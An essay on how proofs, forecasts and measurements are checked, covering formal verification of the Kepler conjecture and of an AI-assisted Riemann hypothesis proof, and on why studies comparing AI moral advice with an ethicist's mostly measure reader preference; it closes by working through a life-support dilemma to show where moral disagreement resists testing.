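In the early 1990s Thomas Hales published counterexamples to Wu-Yi Hsiang's claimed proof of the Kepler conjecture. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the dispute made the research area "toxic" for a few years. In 1998 he and Sam Ferguson announced their own proof, which relied on long computer calculations. A journal assigned twelve referees, who worked on it for years and then gave up from exhaustion. The full proof came out nearly eight years after Hales and Ferguson submitted it.

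The referees had checked many individual claims and found them essentially correct. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that they were strongly convinced the approach worked but could not certify every step. So the experts were probably right, but could not say so with the confidence mathematicians expect of a proof.

Hales started the formalization because the wait frustrated him. His team finished in 2014, after correcting hundreds of small errors and one significant error in the hardest part of the original text. They had also reorganized the argument around a different way of dividing up space. Hales and colleagues state that they verified this new proof, not the one the referees had read. The conjecture is still proved, since one valid proof is enough.

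They took trouble over the formal statement too. The usual version of the conjecture refers to density in infinite space, which is awkward to define. The formal version counts the balls of radius 1 whose centres lie inside a large sphere of radius *r*. If *N* is that number, the theorem says that for every packing there is a constant *c* such that, for all *r* of at least 1,

*N* ≤ π*r*³ / √18 + *cr*².

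The volume of the large sphere is *r*³ times that of one ball, so the balls fill about *N* / *r*³ of it. Dividing both sides by *r*³ gives *N* / *r*³ ≤ π / √18 + *c* / *r*. As *r* grows, *c* / *r* approaches zero, which leaves π / √18, or about 0.74. Unlike a kernel, a mathematician can confirm that this is what Kepler meant, and doing so takes a few minutes.

Comparing eight years of refereeing with the single day for the Riemann proof would be misleading, because that day covered only the checking of a formal proof. Hales and Ferguson submitted an argument for people to read, and turning it into a formal proof took another decade. Alpöge's proof was already formal, after what Quanta Magazine's reporter, in Torres's summary, describes as months of expert-guided work with Claude. Referees could hardly have checked it. Alpöge first put the written version at more than 250,000 pages, then admitted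 that this was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which would take one referee more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day.

A second claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared on the same day, and it had to go through traditional refereeing. Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the draft, and about eight hours later he added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Somebody still has to judge whether each reported problem is real and whether Masullo can repair it.

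### What the check left open

The check established that the Riemann hypothesis follows from Lean's axioms, but no proof checker can establish that those axioms are true. For this theorem, it is enough that they are consistent. If the hypothesis were false, there would be a nontrivial zero off the critical line, and a long enough calculation could confirm it. That calculation would be a proof in Lean that the hypothesis is false. Lean's axioms would then prove both the hypothesis and its negation, so they would be inconsistent. Someone who doubts that infinite sets exist, but accepts that reasoning about them never leads to a contradiction, should therefore accept the Riemann hypothesis.

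The check also doesn't measure whether a theorem matters. Mathematicians care about the Riemann hypothesis partly because they had already proved many results that depend on it. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, with a guarantee that depended on the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. That guarantee now holds, and people can rely on it without understanding the new proof. Another fast test, from 2002, needs no such assumption. Results that assume the hypothesis for a wider family of functions remain conditional, because the theorems cover only Dirichlet L-functions, according to Sutherland's page.

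The check also doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

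Some philosophers think this lack of understanding means the problem isn't really solved. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. Until recently nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without understanding its main ideas, so the two usually came together. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. They made this argument about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and later, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, applied it to Alpöge's proof.

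De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians wanted more than to know that the hypothesis is true. But they accept that a formal proof secures certainty, so much of this disagreement is about what to call a "solution". They also describe the opposite problem with William Thurston's geometrization theorem, from the study of three-dimensional spaces, which conveyed a major insight but whose incomplete proofs threatened to hold up other people's work. Without a complete proof, mathematicians can understand the ideas behind a result and still be unsure whether it is true, which is no longer the case for the Riemann hypothesis.

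Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that people have checked in Lean, but he thinks doing so is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't consider himself to know that OpenAI's theorems are true until he has studied the proofs and convinced himself. Most people who accept the Riemann proof are indeed trusting somebody else's computer. But journal readers trust referees in the same way, and they can't rerun a referee's review as they could a Lean check. Studying a proof personally doesn't guarantee that it's correct either, as the hundreds of errors in the Kepler text show. Friedman's standard makes more sense for understanding a theorem than for being sure of it.

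People have started trying to understand the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three steps. The first, and by far the hardest, shows that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below a limit across long stretches of numbers. The second shows that a zero to the right of the line would push those sums over the limit, so there can't be one. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs every non-trivial zero at *s* with another at 1 − *s*. A zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right, so there can't be one there either.

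Number theorists are familiar with the second and third steps, so people lack only an explanation of the first. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a 265-page guide, with the help of three AI systems, for readers who know classical number theory. The 22 November version reduces the main inequality to thirteen simpler claims. It doesn't fully prove any of them, and it relies on the Lean code for parts of the argument that nobody has yet written out for people to read.

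## Moral advice from an AI system and from an ethicist: what the comparisons measured

Moral advice has no equivalent of a proof checker, so researchers who compare an AI system's advice with an ethicist's usually ask other people which is better. In the best-known comparison, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, Danica Dillion of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and her colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o against Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. On average, people rated GPT-4o's advice higher. The paper's title describes this as rivalling an ethicist in "perceived moral expertise", since the ratings measured what people thought of the advice, not whether it was right.

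### GPT-4o, GPT-4 and The Ethicist

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than the ethicist Kwame Anthony Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The researchers hadn't told them that some of the advice came from an AI system. In another experiment for the same paper, 501 US adults slightly preferred moral explanations by an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to those by other members of the public.

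GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead. Its training data may also have included some of Appiah's answers. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that the period covered by the data overlapped with the dates of the columns. In their own comparison, they used GPT-4 and 20 dilemmas that the column published after that model's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of style, so that readers would be less likely to choose on style alone.

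Some participants rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. GPT-4's advice averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 points lower to 0.48 points higher. The difference, 0.08 standard deviations, is too small to distinguish from chance. Other participants saw both answers and chose the more useful one. The intervals below are converted from the odds that Meincke and colleagues report.

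| Who chose | Share of choices for GPT-4's advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople recruited online | 59.6% | 53–68% |
| Business students | 51.3% | 43–60% |
| Academics and clergy | 55.5% | 34–75% |
| Everyone | 57% | 50–64% |

Only 11 academics and clergy made these choices, so the result is compatible with a clear expert preference for either adviser.

### Students and philosophers

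An earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), compared GPT-4 with undergraduates, a lower bar than an ethicist. The researchers asked GPT-4 and 68 students to explain why ten actions, ranging from armed robbery to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or weren't wrong. They picked the best student answer for each action, and 286 US adults compared it with GPT-4's. On a scale from −10 (preferring GPT-4 every time) to +10 (preferring the student every time), the median score for overall quality was −1.4. The reported effect size is large (*r* = 0.64) because most participants favored GPT-4, but the typical participant favored it only slightly.

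Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six AI models with both laypeople and professional philosophers. They wrote up 12 new dilemmas with irrelevant details mixed in, and 586 laypeople judged pairs of responses on five questions, such as which one best identified the morally important features. The analysis gives each system a coefficient β relative to the lay respondents. The chance that a judge prefers the system's response to the layperson's is then

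1 / (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's β for identifying the important features was −0.35, so judges would prefer its response about 41% of the time. GPT-4o's β had been +0.33, or about 58%, on familiar dilemmas from published studies, which usually contain only the details that matter. The models' advantage therefore depended partly on someone else having already removed the irrelevant facts.

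The philosophers did no better than the laypeople on any of the five questions, even though the researchers had selected the best philosopher's answer to each dilemma. Kilov and colleagues take this to suggest that laypeople reason about these cases as well as philosophers do. But the ratings also fit another explanation, that lay judges can't recognize better reasoning. Spectators can misjudge a move in Go too, but programs can test the move by playing on from the position.

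For *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for a good analysis of each dilemma, and an automated judge checks an AI system's analysis against them. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), Zhu and Lazar tested how much the scores depend on the criteria and on the task. On 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 scored 68.2 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.9. When the models wrote criteria themselves, as the philosophers had, they covered 88% and 89% of the philosophers' criteria. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

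However, covering the philosophers' points isn't strong evidence of good judgement. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, covered 86% of them, and a long list is more likely to include any given point. Two advisers can also list the same considerations and recommend opposite actions. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) describes a test in which three philosophy specialists wrote a separate checklist for each of three ethical perspectives. Such checklists can show whether an answer meets one perspective's standards, but not which perspective to prefer when the perspectives conflict.

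### What a preference shows

These ratings show which advice people prefer, trust or find useful. One of the researchers behind the GPT-4 comparison told Knowledge at Wharton, their business school's publication, that they were testing whether the advice was useful in the eyes of its readers, "Nothing more, nothing less." That may be exactly the right measure for a company planning an advice service, but it is poorly suited to settling a dispute over which adviser is right.

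In some comparisons, the two sides agreed. Both GPT-4 and the student wrote that the armed robbery was wrong, so anyone who preferred GPT-4's answer was choosing between two explanations of the same verdict. Kilov and colleagues asked which side had better combined reasons into a clear conclusion, a question a judge can answer without deciding whether the conclusion is correct.

People's preferences can also change while the advice stays the same. In Meincke and colleagues' main experiment, with 642 laypeople, the group that wasn't told the source of the advice chose GPT-4's in 53.7% of cases, and the group that was told chose it in 46.8%. Knowing the source may reasonably change how much people trust advice, but it doesn't change whether the advice is right. *A moral Turing test* (2026), which used much older models, also found that people agreed less with a justification if they believed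 an AI system had written it.

The effect of style on ratings of moral advice is hard to separate from that of quality. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes GPT-4's high ratings to its language. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers who compared GPT-4 with Appiah, similarly says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good.

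Willingness to follow advice is even weaker evidence of its quality. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that people followed moral advice as readily when it came without reasons as when it came with them, whether the researchers attributed it to a chatbot or to a moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues suspect that advice of either kind gives people an easy way out of a dilemma.

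### When approval is evidence of correctness

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects in Scientific American to treating the average opinion of crowd workers, who may have read the answers quickly, as more reliable than Appiah's long consideration. A defender of the ratings could fairly reply that they can be evidence without being more reliable than Appiah. If many informed people think hard about two answers and most approve of the same one, that seems to be at least some evidence that it is better.

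Condorcet's jury theorem shows when this works. Suppose one of two answers is right, and each of 101 people independently has a 55% chance of choosing it. The majority will then choose the right answer about 84% of the time, and with enough people it will almost never be wrong. But if each person's chance is 45%, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time, and adding people lowers that further. The defence therefore needs some reason to think that raters do better than chance on the kind of question they are rating. There is such a reason for crowds on prediction markets, because people have compared their forecasts with what happened. A moral rater's accuracy, like a radiologist's, can't be calculated from the rater's own answers.

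The theorem also assumes that people make mistakes independently. If they all tend to prefer warm, confident prose, 900 raters may be hardly more reliable than nine. People's preference for an answer is evidence that it is right only if they would have been less likely to prefer it if it were wrong.

Researchers could check some of the claims the defence depends on. They could test whether raters read the dilemma carefully and understood the facts, and whether their preferences stay the same after a change of style or a good objection. They could plant factual errors and contradictions in the advice, as the DeepFact researchers planted errors in research reports, and count how many the raters catch. They could also recruit people from different moral traditions, who are less likely to share the same assumptions. Dillion and colleagues' raters were all in the United States.

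Raters who passed all of these tests would be good at spotting mistakes of fact and logic. Careless advice often contains such mistakes, so the raters' approval would be useful evidence that a piece of advice wasn't careless. It would be much weaker evidence about which of two careful answers is better when the answers rest on different values, unless someone also showed that the raters are good at choosing values. Whether anyone could show that is part of a larger argument about how to calibrate moral experts.

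Using ethicists' judgments instead of the public's still leaves the problem of disagreement. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and ethical frameworks. The article describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give medical ethics advice from one ethicist's verdicts. It needed a definite answer for every training case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A panel can settle disagreements by majority vote, but the result may then depend on who chose the panel.

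### One dilemma in parts

One of Kilov and colleagues' dilemmas concerns two sisters, Sakura and Hinata, who have been close for 50 years. Hinata developed a lung infection after cancer surgery, and treatment failed. She is in a medically induced coma on a breathing machine and left no instructions for such a case. The doctors tell Sakura that Hinata is unlikely to recover and that the machine is needed elsewhere. What should Sakura do?

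Suppose one adviser tells Sakura to let the doctors take Hinata off the machine, and another tells her to ask them not to. The advisers may disagree partly because they believe different things about the case.

| Factual question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| How likely is Hinata to recover on the machine? | Records of similar patients |
| Can she feel anything? | Measurements of brain activity, though they may be inconclusive |
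| How much would the machine help another patient? | Hospital records and survival data |
| Did she ever say what she would want? | Her friends, her messages and her doctors |
| Who has the legal right to decide? | The law where the hospital is |

One outcome can't show whether a 5% chance of recovery was the right estimate, and if the doctors take the machine away and Hinata dies, nobody will know whether she would have recovered on it. But both advisers can agree that these questions have answers and agree on what would count as evidence.

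Even deciding which facts are relevant can take judgement. The description mentions that both sisters enjoyed windsurfing, presumably as one of the irrelevant details, but an adviser could reasonably treat it as a clue to whether Hinata would accept living with a severe disability.

Now suppose both advisers accept the same facts. Hinata has a 5% chance of surviving with the machine and none without it. Another patient has a 60% chance with the machine and a 10% chance without it. Moving the machine lowers Hinata's chance by 5 percentage points and raises the other patient's by 50, so the expected number of survivors rises by 0.45. Neither adviser can reject this arithmetic while accepting the figures.

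The advisers can get further with logic if they state their principles. If Sakura should do whatever saves the most lives on average, she should give up the machine. If nobody may withdraw life support from a patient who might recover and hasn't consented, she should refuse. If relatives should carry out a patient's known wishes, nothing follows yet, because Hinata's wishes are unknown. A proof checker could confirm each of these steps. It could also confirm that the first two principles can't both hold without exceptions, since they require opposite actions in this case, but it couldn't determine which one the advisers should give up.

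Many people would take a position in between, on which Sakura should care about the stranger but may care more about her sister. If she counts Hinata's survival as *w* times as important as the stranger's, she should keep the machine when

0.05*w* > 0.50, or *w* > 10.

Suppose one adviser thinks *w* should be 3 and the other thinks 8. They disagree about how much loyalty to a sister should count, but both would tell Sakura to give up the machine. If new tests raised Hinata's chance with the machine to 25%, the threshold would fall to 2, and both would tell her to keep it. If the tests put her chance at 10%, the threshold would be 5, and they would give opposite advice. Better medical information can therefore end or start a disagreement about what to do without changing either adviser's values.

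At 10%, the advisers may agree on every fact in the table and every step of the calculation and still disagree about *w*. A third adviser may reject the calculation altogether, perhaps because withdrawing treatment from Hinata would be wrong whatever the numbers are, or because it is the hospital's job to share out machines and Sakura's job to speak for her sister. Waiting to see whether Sakura regrets her decision wouldn't settle these disagreements, since people sometimes regret doing the right thing. A survey could show how many people agree with each adviser, but every adviser could accept the result and still give Sakura the same advice.

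## What the tests have in common, and which of their features the moral case lacks

Sakura's two advisers can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about *w*, how many times more her sister's survival should count than a stranger's. The nearest thing to a test is a vote by a panel of ethicists or members of the public. The table's last row describes such a vote, and the other rows describe the tests from the earlier cases.

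| | Fixed in advance | Independence | Repeatable | Fit | Correctable | Timely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game results | Yes | Yes | Only by playing a new game | Exact for who won, looser for who is better | Yes, by recounting | Hours |
| Physical measurement | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, at a cost | Good, except for proteins with several shapes | Yes, from the raw data | Months, sometimes years |
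| Weather | Yes | Mostly | The analysis, not the storm | Good for accuracy, weaker for usefulness | Yes, after the season | Days |
| Event forecasting | Mostly, but wording can fail | Mostly | No | Good for short-range questions | Sometimes | Days to decades |
| Proof checking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exact for the formal statement | Yes | Minutes to hours |
| Moral dilemma | Only the voting procedure | Not of the disputed values | Yes, but another panel may differ | Poor | Only mistakes of fact or logic | Days |

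The players in a Go match produce the result, but it still counts as independent because the score doesn't depend on who they think is stronger. Physical measurement is only mostly independent, because crystallographers may have used the disputed prediction to determine the phases of their diffraction data.

Weather gets the same entry because the National Hurricane Center scores its forecasts against its own record. Forecasters can avoid this by using other centres' records. Britain's weather service, the Met Office, scores its hurricane forecasts against storm positions from centres in Tokyo, Miami and Hawaii, according to its *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025*. It starts with the positions those centres report in real time, and has found that switching to their final best tracks usually changes a season's average errors only slightly. The judgement used in smoothing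 a best track therefore seems to matter little for average track errors, though it may matter more for wind speed.

Errors in event forecasting can only sometimes be corrected. ForecastBench rescores its questions when a data set changes, but Polymarket did not change its decision on the Ukrainian minerals deal.

The moral row has good entries for speed and repeatability. A panel can vote within days, much faster than a hospital can learn whether a mammogram reader missed a cancer, and anyone can convene another panel. But any opinion survey has these features. The advisers disagree about what *w* should be, and the vote measures what the panel's members think it should be. The advisers could agree beforehand on who sits on the panel and how to count the votes, without either accepting that the winning number would be right.

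### Exact answers and answers about the world

A Go result and a correctly checked proof have no margin of error because they depend only on rules or axioms that people have written down. The philosopher John Searle's *Constitutive Rules* distinguishes rules that regulate an existing activity from rules that make a new one possible. A speed limit regulates driving, which would exist without it. Kicking a ball into a net, an example from Searle's *Human Social Reality and Language*, is a goal only because the rules of a game count it as one, and winning at Go depends on rules in the same way.

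Measurements and events concern things that would exist without any rules for scoring them. A protein folds whether or not anyone calculates a GDT_TS. But using measurements and events as ground truth brings error, delay or both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 the Institute could score 38 near-term questions, on which superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well. Their forecasts for later in the century, the tournament's main purpose, will take decades to score. Even on ForecastBench, which includes many short-range questions, a new system must wait 50 days for a place on the main leaderboard, according to the Institute.

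### One trial or many

In July 2026 a single example disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerned polynomial maps, which move every point of a space according to polynomial formulas. It said that if such a map's Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. In two dimensions, the determinant measures how much the map stretches areas near each point. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes it.

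Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that the AI model Claude Fable had helped to find. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but that the map sends several points to the same place, so no map can undo it. Checking this requires computing one determinant and making a few substitutions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, describe a check in the proof assistant Isabelle dated the day of the announcement. The counterexample left the two-dimensional case open, but it is enough on its own to disprove the conjecture in higher dimensions.

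A single correct forecast may be luck and proves little about skill, but a counterexample found by luck is as good as any other.

The number of trials a test needs depends more on the claim than on the field. One good measurement can show where a helix sits in one protein, but CASP16 used 101 targets to compare prediction methods. The Jacobian counterexample settled a conjecture, but showing whether AI systems are better mathematicians than people would take many problems. Scoring the two moral advisers on 1,000 dilemmas would require a correct answer to each one, so the original difficulty would recur with every dilemma.

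### What people still have to decide

Each of these tests depends on choices that people make. The organisers of a Go match choose the komi, the points White gets for moving second. Biologists fit a chain of atoms to blurred data, and hurricane specialists smooth a storm's track. Someone has to word each forecasting question and write each formal statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that included a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

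These choices rarely stop a test from working, because the two sides can usually agree on them without agreeing who is right. Lee Sedol could accept a komi of 7.5 while expecting to win easily. A mathematician who thought the Riemann hypothesis was false could agree on its meaning with one who thought it was true. Two forecasters who disagree about how likely a treaty is to be signed can agree on what would count as signing it.

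Two sides can agree on a test most easily before the result is known, when neither can tell which choice will help it. The exceptions fit this explanation, because people already knew which side each answer would favour when they argued about whether KataGo had really lost by passing and whether President Zelensky had worn a suit.

Sometimes people can also check a choice against other evidence. After biologists used AlphaFold to reinterpret one protein's NMR data, they checked the revised structure against measurements they had not used to revise it. Zhu and Lazar had no such check when they rewrote philosophers' criteria for good moral analysis. GPT-5.4 proposed the changes and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, although the researchers were also scoring both models.

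Favouritism towards those two models can't explain the rise in scores, because each of the 13 models gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points. But AI models in general may more easily meet criteria that an AI model has reworded, so the new criteria may be fairer or just easier. They barely distinguish a weak model from a strong one, since the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 on them and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. The benchmark's rules support the rewriting because they require general criteria, but they cover only how to write a criterion, not which moral considerations matter most. Zhu and Lazar also acknowledge that no philosophers wrote analyses to be scored against the same criteria, so nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a human expert's.

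The advisers would find it hard to agree even on a panel. The one who thinks *w* should be 3 would object to a panel of people who have nursed a dying sister, and the one who thinks it should be 8 might object to a panel of hospital managers. Each can guess from a panel's members roughly what number it will choose, so choosing the panel would reopen the dispute.

### Rules both sides accept

The dispute over *w* lacks four things that the other tests rely on: constitutive rules that both sides accept, an instrument that responds to the disputed property, a later event that both sides agree would settle it, and shared premises from which the answer follows. Other moral questions have some of these, at least in part.

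Promises come closest to having constitutive rules. Searle, in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, starts from the fact that Jones said "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." In suitable conditions, saying this counts as making a promise, and making a promise means taking on an obligation. Jones is therefore obligated to pay Smith, so he ought to pay. Every step seems to follow from what a promise is, much as a win at Go follows from the position of the stones.

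But the argument, as Grünberg sets out in a commentary, requires other things to be equal, both to show that Jones is still under the obligation and to show that he ought to act on it. Searle accepts that judging whether they are equal often involves values. If Jones needs his last five dollars to get an injured child to hospital, the rules of promising don't determine whether he should pay Smith first. The rules of Go have no such condition, so a player who is behind at the end can't appeal to other considerations to claim a win.

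Philosophers also disagree about where the obligation to keep a promise comes from. Hindriks contrasts Searle's view, that it comes from the institution of promising, with the common view that it comes from moral principles. People who disagree about this can still agree that Jones should normally pay, so shared rules settle many everyday questions about promises. If Sakura had promised never to let the doctors switch off the machine, both advisers would probably count the promise as a reason to refuse, but they could still disagree about whether it outweighed a stranger's much better chance of survival.

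An agreed procedure can also supply rules. The philosopher John Rawls gave the example of a fair lottery, in which only the draw makes a result right. If two patients had equal claims to one machine, a hospital could toss a coin, and the loser could hardly say that the wrong patient had won. But Sakura's advisers disagree about whether to treat the two patients' claims as equal, and they would have to settle that before agreeing that a coin toss was fair. Accepted rules are therefore completely absent for *w*, but absent to varying degrees for promises and for procedures that people have accepted beforehand.

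### An instrument for the disputed property

A blood pressure cuff responds to the patient's blood pressure, but moral questionnaires measure the person who answers them. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) give the example in *Position* of questions about how much people care about harm. Two people may care equally and still disagree about what to do. One may add up the harm to everyone affected, while the other refuses to use a person merely as a means, however much harm that would prevent.

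Kierans and colleagues distinguish two tasks for an AI system. The first is to predict what share of a population would give each answer to a moral question. If 70% of people would keep Hinata on the machine, a survey can show that a system predicting 70% is right. The second is to derive a verdict from a particular moral theory and the relevant facts, by steps valid under that theory. A system can succeed at either task and fail at the other. For example, it might predict public opinion perfectly but be unable to give a sound argument for any verdict.

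Both tasks could have good answer keys, but only the first has one now. Kierans and colleagues found no shared record of what each theory requires. Each benchmark uses its own version, so a model may do well on one version of a theory and badly on another. Experts could improve this by agreeing on what a utilitarian, for example, should conclude in a range of cases. But neither key would settle *w*, because the advisers' disagreement isn't about what most people think or what a named theory implies.

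MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that existing benchmarks define moral competence differently and reach different conclusions about what AI models can do. When two thermometers disagree, people can put both in melting ice, whose temperature is known. Moral cases that nearly everyone finds clear could expose a badly broken benchmark in a similar way. But an adviser who sets *w* at 3 and one who sets it at 8 would probably both pass, since they would agree about the clear cases.

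The same obstacle affects debate, a method in which AI systems argue for opposing answers so that a judge can find the right one. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) points out that researchers need a ground truth to validate the winning answer. They can use questions with known answers to measure how often debate leads judges to the truth, but the results may not carry over to questions about which values to hold.

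*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring structural conditions instead, without using human judgements as a baseline. A condition of this kind might be that an adviser gives the same *w* when two cases differ only in the patients' names. An adviser who failed would have made a mistake by anyone's standards. But both of Sakura's advisers could pass while giving different values of *w*. People can therefore build tests that detect inconsistency, ignorance of the facts or distance from public opinion, but they have no test that shows how much a sister's life should count.

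### A later event that decides

Some moral disagreements depend on what happens later. Suppose two doctors agree that a hospital should allocate its machines in whatever way saves the most lives, but disagree about which way that is. The hospital could try both methods on enough patients and compare the survival rates. How the hospital ought to treat its patients is a moral question, but the doctors disagree only about a prediction.

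Sakura's advisers have no such event to wait for. If Hinata dies, that is as consistent with a *w* of 3 as with a *w* of 8, because neither number is a prediction about her. A dry day surprises a forecaster who gave rain an 80% chance more than one who gave it 60%, but no medical outcome should surprise one adviser more than the other if they started with the same medical estimates.

Waiting for opinion to settle would decide the dispute only if both advisers had already accepted future opinion as the standard. Suppose that in 50 years 90% of people think *w* should be about 3. Forecasts of that result could be given Brier scores, but the adviser who says 8 wasn't predicting opinion, and could reply that people had become too cold towards their families.

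### Premises both sides share

Proof checkers can already check moral arguments. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, used the proof checker Isabelle to check an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argues that anyone who acts freely for a purpose must regard that purpose as good, and needs freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose at all. He concludes that this person must claim a right to freedom and well-being, and that every other agent has the same right. Isabelle can verify the whole formal proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop.

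To make the argument valid, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated. One is that if something is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, and is possible, there is an obligation to bring it about. A sceptic can reject this premise by admitting to needing freedom but denying that the need puts anyone under an obligation. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also used a program to find a small example in which all the premises hold, which shows that the premises are consistent but not that they are true.

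The check made the dispute more precise by showing sceptics which premises they would have to reject, but it can't make them accept those premises. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) encodes Immanuel Kant's ethics in Isabelle by adding about 100 lines of code to a related logic of obligation. One of its examples is whether someone short of cash may borrow money by falsely promising to repay it. A utilitarian could write a third set of premises. Isabelle's kernel would accept valid arguments from all three sets, so it can't be used to choose among the theories.

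People often share moral premises at a less basic level. Toulmin (1982), in *Equity and Principles*, describes working in the mid-1970s with a US national commission on the ethics of research on human subjects. Its eleven members, who included scientists, lawyers and theologians, came close to agreement on almost every recommendation, even detailed ones, as long as they took one kind of difficult case at a time and compared it with clearer ones. Many observers had expected them to get nowhere. When they explained their reasons, the Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones. The members were surer of their shared verdicts, on questions such as how to get consent for research on five-year-olds, than of the principles that were supposed to justify them.

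Sunstein, in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, quotes a similar observation by John Stuart Mill that people agree more easily on intermediate principles than on first principles. In mathematics, the reverse is usually true. Lean can trace a theorem back to three standard axioms, and a mathematician who accepts those has to accept the theorem. The commissioners shared enough verdicts to argue from, even though they had no common axioms.

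The commission is one case, and Toulmin uses it to support a general argument against relying on principles. Members of an official body that has to produce recommendations also have reasons to compromise. Their agreement wasn't independent evidence that they were right, any more than agreement among radiologists with the same training would be. Toulmin contrasts the commission with the public debate over abortion, where one side insisted on an unqualified right to life and the other on an unqualified right to choose. He blames the appeal to principles for the deadlock, but the two sides may also have had fewer clear cases in common to start from.

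Sakura's advisers could try the commission's method by changing the numbers. Taking Hinata off the machine lowers her chance of survival by 5 percentage points. With *w* at 3, Sakura should keep the machine if the stranger would gain less than 15 points from it. With *w* at 8, she should keep it if the stranger would gain less than 40. The advisers therefore agree about every gain below 15 points and every gain above 40, and disagree only in between. If the second adviser decided that Sakura should give up the machine for a gain of 30 points, that adviser's *w* could be no higher than 6, and the two would then disagree only between 15 and 30. To narrow that range further, they would need another case inside it that both thought was clear.

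## Whether the missing features are peculiar to morality, and what their absence shows

If Sakura's advisers never find another case they agree on, they will keep disagreeing about *w*, the weight she should give her sister's survival relative to a stranger's. Sakura could instead ask which adviser has the better moral judgement. People who know no meteorology choose between weather forecasters by their records. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can choose between moral advisers this way, and about whether mathematics and ordinary eyesight would pass the tests that moral judgement fails.

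### How a layperson can check an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. Laypeople don't trust their own opinions on the subject, so they seem unable to tell how often either expert has been right. Goldman answers that a question can be too hard for them at one time and easy at another. In 2000, few people could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check by looking up. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, a layperson can infer, without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer knows something.

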